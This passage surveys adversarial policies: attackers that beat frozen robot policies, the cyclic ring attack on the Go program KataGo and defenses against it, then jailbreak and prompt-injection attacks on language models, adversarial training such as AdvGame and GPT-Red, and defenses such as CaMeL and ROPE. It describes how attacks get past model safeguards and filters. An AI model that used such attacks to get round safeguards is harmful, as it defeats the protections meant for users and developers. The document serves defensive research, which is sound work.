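Here $T$ is the game's own transition rule, and the sum averages over the victim's possible actions $a$. The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with one player. Like Zhang and colleagues' adversary, the attacker can therefore use a standard learning algorithm without seeing inside the victim's network.

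The robot that leans left or right against a shove shows how much this helps. Suppose training taught the robot to lean left 70% of the time. If a pusher always shoves from the right, the robot leans the wrong way 70% of the time and scores 0.3 on average, compared with the 0.5 it could guarantee by choosing a side with a fair coin. The pusher can discover this habit by trying each side a few dozen times and counting how often the robot leans the wrong way. A robot that was still learning would start leaning right more often, but a frozen one keeps leaning left 70% of the time.

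Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because makers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training does not introduce new faults.

### The blocker that never stands up

The victims were simulated robots from an earlier project. They had learned to compete through *self-play*, in which policies train against current or older copies of themselves or their regular opponents. They trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a positive reward if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew, given at the end of each episode.

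In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker wins 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position, never stands up, and wins 86%. The runner falls over although the blocker never touches it.

One possible explanation is that the runner had only met upright opponents, so any strange behavior would confuse it. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move. Each won less than 1% of episodes, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. The result was less clear in *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shootout, where random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time.

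To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues ran a *masking test*. They replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner can see the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

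A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but becomes almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker follows the same policy whether or not the runner can see it, so if it won by getting in the way, a blind runner should do no better than a sighted one. The attack must therefore work through what the runner observes. Seeing the blocker's posture affects the runner in much the same way as the false readings from Zhang and colleagues' adversary affected its victims, except that the runner's observations are true and no $\epsilon$ limits them.

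Masking is a poor defense because a runner that cannot see its opponent loses to ordinary blockers. The masking test also does not show what goes wrong in the runner's network. Gleave and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity and found that the adversarial blocker produced patterns very unlike those from normal play. But random movement produced patterns almost as unusual, and the runner coped with it easily.

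The rules of each game constrained the attackers. In *Sumo Humans*, a player that falls over loses, so the attacker could not win by lying down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than the best normal opponents. Attackers did much worse when four-legged robots played the same game. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having 15 joint positions with which to influence the victim instead of 24. But the victim also had four legs in this version, which presumably made it harder to topple.

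Gleave and colleagues then continued the runner's training against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the attacker could no longer handle a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

New attackers trained against both improved runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. They also lay on the ground, but they won through physical contact, by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the defense seemed to have stopped attacks that work by confusion alone. They suggested training against a growing pool of varied attackers.

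### Why self-play seemed to offer protection

Self-play looks like a good way to prepare for opponents without a budget. The training partner may use every legal move, it gets stronger as the learner does, and nobody has to list its strategies in advance. In theory, idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can gain an advantage over an equilibrium policy.

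Rock-paper-scissors shows why self-play can fall short. A program that always learns to beat its latest version cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back. Each version beats the previous one but loses every game to an opponent that plays the option that beats it. The equilibrium policy plays each option a third of the time, and a program can approach it by responding to the average of all its past play instead of its latest version.

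A game is *non-transitive* when player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some researchers had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, since a strong player generally beats a weaker one whatever their styles. If so, self-play should work well at the highest levels.

*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from this ideal. Let $W(\nu, \mu)$ be the probability that opponent $\nu$ beats policy $\mu$. In a game where two perfect players would each win half the time, the exploitability of $\mu$ is

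$$\max_{\nu}\ W(\nu, \mu) - \frac{1}{2}$$

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states, but any trained attacker provides a lower bound. If an attacker wins 90% of its games against the victim, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game through self-play and plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. More search, measured in *visits*, makes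 KataGo play better.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo. The runner in the earlier experiment might have lost simply because it was below human standard, but KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, so general weakness would not explain its losses.

The attacker could place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not inspect the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method:

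1. Start the attacker's network with random parameters.
2. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When searching for a move, predict KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. Ordinary self-play would assume that the opponent thinks like the player.
3. Update the attacker using only its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version, and eventually give KataGo more search.

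The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through the territory KataGo had surrounded. KataGo considered the game over and passed, the attacker passed too, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, the scattered stones meant that KataGo's territory did not count. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so this result reflects KataGo's handling of a formality more than its skill. Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

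They trained a second attacker against this patched version, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

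This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.47. With 10 million visits per move, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even the low end is above half.

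Wang and colleagues put the attacker's training at about 14% of the computation used for KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so this training did not make it a better Go player overall. Go is thus still non-transitive at a superhuman level, since amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every amateur who plays normally.

Other Go programs had the same weakness. The same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against such programs. One of the paper's coauthors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone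 head start, which would normally let a human professional beat any opponent.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practice and analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness, which a program found by searching for wins.

### Three defenses

A novice can learn in minutes to stop the cyclic attack. The victim's ring encloses a small group of the attacker's stones, and the victim can save the ring by capturing that group first. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a superhuman program should be able to learn this too. They tested three defenses and trained new attackers against each defended program.

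The first defense uses hand-made positions. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo with only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

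The second defense repeats this contest for nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

The third defense replaces the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might have been unable to recognize a whole ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program based on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

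The table shows how new attackers performed. The third column gives the computation used to train each attacker, and any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the defended program.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's share of computation | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
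| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
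| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The share for the original attack is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's figure is 467% because its attacker started from the original one, which had already used 2,223 days of training on one V100 graphics processor, while the transformer itself had only 563. The attacker's additional training took 409 days, about 73% of what the transformer used. This experiment shows that changing the network does not remove the weakness, but it does not show that attacking a transformer takes little compute.

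Nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring. The exception was the *gift attack*, listed at 91% in the table, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo plays as if it could then capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives.

The nine rounds went much as Gleave and colleagues' experiment had. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers. But an attacker with no access to the intermediate versions, starting from a point before the original attacker had learned the ring trick, found another form of it and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The defense also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version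 lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

### Why each fix covered so little

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explained why learning to handle one ring of stones does not protect KataGo against the next. Rings differ in size, in the empty space they enclose, in whether the stones inside can survive, in how many free points each group has, and in many other ways, and these features combine into an enormous number of situations. KataGo handles similar fights between ordinary groups well because self-play produces many of them, but rings are rare in self-play, and what it learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well enough. An attacker needs only one variation that works and has little reason to look for others once it finds one, so the defender learns about one or two faults at a time.

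The gift attack has a different cause, according to the developer. The same arrangement of stones appears fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless because the rule against repetition does not matter. KataGo seems to have learned that it is always harmless, since its network makes the same predictions in these positions when the developer changes the rule. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the mistake with the ring.

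The domain-randomization problem appears again here, even though nobody set any ranges. Self-play could in principle produce every ring, since all of them are legal positions. But the program's own play determines which positions it trains on, so if it never builds rings, playing against a copy of itself will not train it to handle them.

Attacks that took less computation to find would help defenders, because they could train against more of them. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football without training an opponent. The method keeps a collection of starting situations for each of 160 zones of the field, grouped by where the ball is. It repeatedly alters a situation, checks how much worse the program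 does there than a reference player would, and keeps the situations with the largest shortfall. This produces many different failures instead of one. But some of these starting situations may never come up in a real match, whereas KataGo's attacker has to reach its winning position by playing.

### Later versions of KataGo

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used transformer layers, combining them with convolutional layers in one network. On 24 games recorded from the original attacker, the combined network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. They did not train a new attacker against it, and KataGo's history shows that a network that resists recorded attacks can still lose to a newly trained attacker.

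KataGo has since switched to transformers. According to its update log, the developers released the first official transformer networks on July 29, 2026, and began using them for self-play the following month. The strongest network on KataGo's site is now a transformer. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share. The log does not list any tests against newly trained attackers, and the 2024 results are a good reason to run some before assuming the new design has solved the problem.

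A match in July 2026 shows roughly how strong KataGo is when nobody uses these tricks. According to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start in each game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even so, many observers had expected that a single win would be a success for Shin. In the deciding game, he avoided complicated fights and held on to his early lead. By contrast, Wang's coauthor used the ring to beat a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start.

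### Robustness measured in computation

A perturbation radius is not much use for describing the cyclic attacks on KataGo. For an image classifier, the radius is the distance within which no altered image causes a mistake, but strategies in Go have no comparable distance. Every move in a cyclic attack is legal, and most would look unremarkable on their own.

Tseng and colleagues instead ask how much computation it takes to find an attack that works. For a victim $\mu$, they define its *training-compute robustness* at level $p$ as

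$$C_p(\mu) = \min\left\{\text{computation needed to train } \nu \ :\ W(\nu, \mu) \ge 1 - p\right\}$$

The attacker $\nu$ may use no more computation per move than the victim. With $p = 0.5$, $C_p$ is the computation needed to train an opponent that wins at least half its games. Like cryptographic definitions, this definition limits the attacker's resources but not its strategy, so nobody has to guess whether the attack will involve rings, gifts or something new.

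$C_{0.5}$ is never more than the cost of training the victim, because an attacker can always train a copy, which wins half the games. If the attacker steals the finished network, the cost is zero. An attack is therefore interesting only if it costs much less than training the victim did, as most of the attacks on KataGo do.

By this measure the defenses helped. The original attacker used 2,223 processor-days and won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. After the nine rounds, the new attacker that did so well at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and its progress stalled after 1,401 processor-days. The only attacker that still won most games at 4,096 visits had used 7,337 processor-days over the whole series, so the least computation known to be enough to beat KataGo at that setting had roughly tripled. Wang and colleagues also found that retraining their attacker against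 a defended KataGo took more computation for each gain in win rate, and they think much more adversarial training might eventually make such attacks require too much computation to be practical.

These figures are only upper limits, because someone may later find an attack that needs fewer resources. For some classifiers, software can prove that no change within a given radius causes a mistake. No comparable proof exists for the resources needed to attack a Go program, so a high figure may only mean that nobody has searched well. Andam and colleagues' results with thousands of attackers raised the same doubt about robustness within a budget.

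Percentages can also mislead. The attacker that used 1,401 processor-days used 5% as much compute as the defended program's total training, but most of that training had gone into making KataGo good at Go in the first place. The attacker's compute was 21% of the 6,615 processor-days that the nine rounds added. A developer who doubled the ordinary training without making the program any harder to attack would lower the 5% figure to about 3%.

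An attack can also take far more computation to find than to use. Training the cyclic attacker took thousands of processor-days, but the coauthor who studied its games could carry out the attack without a computer's help, and other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs. Once someone discovers an attack on a system that many people can attack, the system's security depends on how quickly the defender can fix the fault.

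### What these attackers could not do

The attackers in these experiments had to obey the rules because the software gave them no other options. They could not change the score, slow down KataGo's computer or alter the record of earlier moves. Wang and colleagues criticize another group's attack on KataGo that inserted extra moves into a game, since someone with the power to choose KataGo's moves could make it resign. Similarly, an intruder with access to the computer that runs the game would not need a ring to win.

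The attackers' only goal was also to win the current game. That goal gave them no reason to hide their methods, lose on purpose during a test or save a trick for a more important match. Researchers can give such an attacker a different goal, but they have to choose it. For example, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) tests programs that learn board games from records of moves. Its attacker looks for the legal move that makes the program most likely to give an illegal reply, whether or not that move helps to win.

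A frozen victim gives the attacker an advantage that it may not have elsewhere. The attacker could query KataGo's network as often as it liked, and KataGo could lose the same way repeatedly without adapting. A human professional who lost a ring of stones would probably watch for rings in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that detect repeated probing or update the victim while an attacker is trying to learn an exploit.

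Go programs might also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Other training methods, which aim more directly at an equilibrium than KataGo's self-play does, have produced strong players of poker and Stratego, games in which a predictable player is easy to exploit. Both groups of researchers consider these methods promising, but neither tested them in Go.

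## Language models as attackers in training and testing

A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on each move. A program that attacks a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model's vocabulary may contain about 100,000 tokens. A 20-token message can therefore take $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ forms, and no rule forbids any of them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* contrasts this with older research on image classifiers, where attackers usually had a distance budget (a limit on how much they could change an image). For attacks on language models, the paper lists "no constraints".

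There are two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a crime. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Both are near the unconstrained end of Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 classification.

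### What still limits the attacker

Researchers who build these attackers limit them in other ways. They give the attacker a list of target behaviors, so it gains nothing from a failure that isn't on the list. They choose a judge, often another language model, to decide whether each attack succeeded, and they cap the number of attempts. The attacker can usually act only through text, so it cannot change the target model's parameters or edit the judge's verdicts.

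An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's Claude models and had five language models from different companies review 6,840 apparent successes. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of them and the most lenient 66.5%. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges confirmed it.

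An attacker's success also depends on how many attempts it gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The measured rates are probably lower because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, but a test limited to one attempt would still have missed most of the danger.

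### A game that is not zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) introduces AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker and a defender together. Each game starts with a request from a dataset, labeled harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites the request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers the new version without seeing the label.

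| Original request | The defender's goal | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect, by giving safe information on a related subject | Make the defender comply |
| Benign | Comply, by giving a helpful answer | Make the defender deflect |

The benign requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, used a zero-sum game, which Paulus and colleagues object makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker words a harmful request so strangely that the defender replies with gibberish, the defender scores badly because gibberish is a poor deflection, and a zero-sum attacker therefore scores well. An attacker that succeeds this way gives the defender little practice with well-disguised requests. Under AdvGame's rules, gibberish helps neither player. A zero-sum reward makes more sense for Hopper, because its designers want to prevent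 every kind of fall.

The attacker's objective is

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}} - \beta \ln \frac{\rho(x \mid c, s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c, s)}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the attacker, $s$ the original request, $c$ its label and $x$ the rewritten version. $R_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's reward, and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model the attacker started from. The average of the logarithm over the attacker's own messages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kim and Sreenath capped with a budget. Paulus and colleagues penalize it instead, with $\beta = 0.1$. Text that the original model would almost never write incurs a large penalty, so the attacker tends to stay within readable language. The defender's objective has the same form.

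One training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of each request in a batch.
2. The defender answers each version twice.
3. For each version, a judge picks the answer that better serves the defender's goal.
4. The judge compares the two versions, using the winning answer to each, and picks the better attack. A version that changed the request's meaning loses to one that kept it.
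5. Both models update, so that winning texts become more likely and losing texts less likely.

The judge compares two texts because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. The attacker and defender are separate networks because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe to release.

Paulus and colleagues then ran three established jailbreak methods against the finished defender. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a request in response to the defender's answers, while GCG uses the defender's gradients and often produces unreadable text. The table shows the success rates of these methods and of AdvGame's own attacker against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

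| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

Training did not include PAIR or TAP, so the defender learned more than how to beat the attacker it trained with. AdvGame protected least against GCG, where it did no better than the zero-sum method. Paulus and colleagues left unreadable attacks out of the game because they expect a separate filter to catch them. They ran all three attacks with default settings. Nobody redesigned an attack for this defense or trained a new attacker against the finished defender, which is the test that KataGo's defenses repeatedly failed.

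Other results suggest that leaving the zero-sum form explains only part of the improvement. One version of AdvGame kept the new rewards and the separate networks but had the judge give scores, as in Self-RedTeam. Jailbreaks from a fixed set, WildJailbreak, succeeded 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam, 22.3% against this version and 8.5% against full AdvGame. The rate against full AdvGame rose to 16.6% when the attacker was kept from improving during training, and to 49.5% when the newest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions, generated the training texts.

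The defense made some models less helpful. A Llama model's answer rate on benign prompts from WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although its answer rate on another test rose slightly. Qwen's rate on the WildJailbreak prompts fell less, from 100% to 94.4%.

### Training at production scale

OpenAI has used a similar game to train its commercial models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that specializes in prompt injection. The attacker used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It may edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can test its attack on the defender a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these limits, and rejected attacks earn no reward. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

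With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), where they alternated between training attackers and defenders. Wallace and colleagues reduced the problem by using many defenders with different weaknesses, so the attacker had to probe each one. Dong and colleagues had earlier trained one simulated robot protagonist against a group of adversaries.

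OpenAI's project summary, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a similar test, Wallace and colleagues measured a success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks chosen to be difficult. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task left out of training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. The attacker had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so even the result below 4% doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker trained to beat it. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

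### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A *static* attack is a text that someone wrote before seeing the defense. Researchers often test defenses on public collections of these texts, which take little effort to reuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

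Three of the twelve defenses used a model trained on a set of known attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of static attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training gives meaningful robustness only if the attacks keep improving during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. This supports the basic design of AdvGame and GPT-Red. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adversarial training stays brittle when the training examples don't cover all of the attacker's strategies.

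Knowing how a defense worked also helped the attacker. Against a defense that relies on a hidden test prompt, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their rates show that the defenses can fail but not what resources an attack would need.

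Franco found a similar difference with newer models and 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways. A second kind of attack reworded the request once to make it more persuasive, without feedback from the target. The adaptive attack, TAP, revised the request in response to the target's answers.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
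| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row overstates the gap because it counts each of a request's six disguises as a separate attempt, but a whole adaptive search as one. The disguises worked 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if each success was on a different request, they worked on at most 1.0% of requests. Adaptive search worked on 8.5%, which is still at least eight times the rate.

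Fable 5.1 was almost as vulnerable to a single persuasive rewording as to an adaptive search, so an attacker doesn't always need feedback. It also looks less robust than Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5's attack success rates were also low partly because it often gave no answer. Among the requests each model answered, the adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% against Fable 5.1.

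Static attacks had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and recent Gemini models had failed on fewer than 1% of attacks collected from a human competition. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports how much the attacker's ability matters. In its attacks, sixteen copies of a language model worked together on each prompt injection and shared notes.

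When three smaller Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts each. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the defending copy resisted in 87 scenarios, and in only 66 when the attacker had up to 320 attempts. A researcher who had only the smaller attackers could therefore have reported a perfect score. Google had switched off the separate defenses that normally surround the model, so a deployed system may do better.

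*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense against prompt injection, avoids the mistake of treating an attacker's failure to learn as evidence of robustness. The paper tested a learned adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attacker never succeeded and so never received a reward to learn from. It claims protection only against static attacks.

### Restricting where an agent's inputs come from

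*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injection. Its attacker is a language model that revises an injection over six rounds. The attacker's only feedback is how often each version worked, and it isn't told which defense is in use. The table shows four results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

| Defense | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
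|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions, partly by asking a language model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues' attack on PIGuard, which also used the filter's confidence score, had succeeded 71% of the time, though with a different setup.

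CaMeL and ROPE gave the best protection. They track the source of each piece of information an agent uses and block sensitive tool calls that depend on information from an untrusted source. If text on a web page leads the model to try to send money to a stranger, they block the payment because the account number came from the web page rather than the user.

Like Coral's use of hashing, CaMeL and ROPE remove an assumption. A filter's designer has to assume that the filter will recognize a malicious instruction however it is worded. With CaMeL and ROPE, the model can treat the instruction as legitimate and still be unable to carry it out.

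Narisetty and colleagues compare this with the history of *SQL injection*, in which attackers typed database commands into ordinary form fields. Programmers solved the problem by changing how they built commands, not by getting better at spotting malicious input. They set each command's structure before inserting the user's text, so the text could no longer act as a command. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so designers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

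The restrictions also assume that the designer writes the right rules and that the system labels every source correctly. A user who pastes in a stranger's text gives it the user's own authority. The restrictions can also block legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number has to come from that file, so the designer must either trust the file or prevent the payment. In AutoDojo, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defense on four of the five models.

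Filters are most vulnerable when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page, and 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task. Against ROPE, DRIFT and Progent, which restrict actions, their success rate was at most 11% for every type of request.

Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. An attacker who studied these defenses' rules might also do better than one with six rounds and no knowledge of them. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, using one attack template and a different, small model. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They do not treat the question as settled. These defenses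 also do little against jailbreaks, where the harm is often in the text itself.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who retested the twelve defenses, has broken many defenses for image classifiers. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said the field had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. One defense from a leading security conference failed after Carlini changed one character in the code used to test it. The classifier's accuracy was 92% on ordinary images and 5% under the corrected attack.

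This happened even though attackers can test image defenses comparatively easily, by following the classifier's gradients directly to an error. Carlini thought that defending language models might be easier, since text offers fewer choices than the pixels of an image, but that checking a defense would be much harder. No formula can determine whether an answer helps someone build a bomb. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples. CaMeL and ROPE arguably follow this advice, since they can work even if the model remains easy to fool.

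For image classifiers, a mathematical certificate can rule out every attack within a given distance. A common method, *randomized smoothing*, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability $p_1$ and the next most frequent has probability $p_2$, the method guarantees that no change smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

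will alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In practice, the method uses cautious estimates of both probabilities.

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a guarantee does not make the answer correct. Suppose a classifier ignores the image and says "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" 25% of the time. The formula gives $r \approx 0.67\sigma$ for every image, so the method certifies "cat" even for a photograph of a dog. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. The guarantee covers only the chosen kind of change, so it may not cover a small rotation. Cullen and colleagues also warn that people who trust a certificate may neglect other protections, and that an attacker who can see certificates learns where not to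 search.

Certificates of this kind do not yet work well for large language models, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, so researchers have to rely on attacks. They also lack a check on those attacks that they had with image classifiers. An attacker who may replace the whole image should always be able to fool a classifier, so if an unlimited attack failed, researchers knew the test was flawed. Automated attacks on language models often failed even without limits, so a failure could mean a strong defense or a weak attack.

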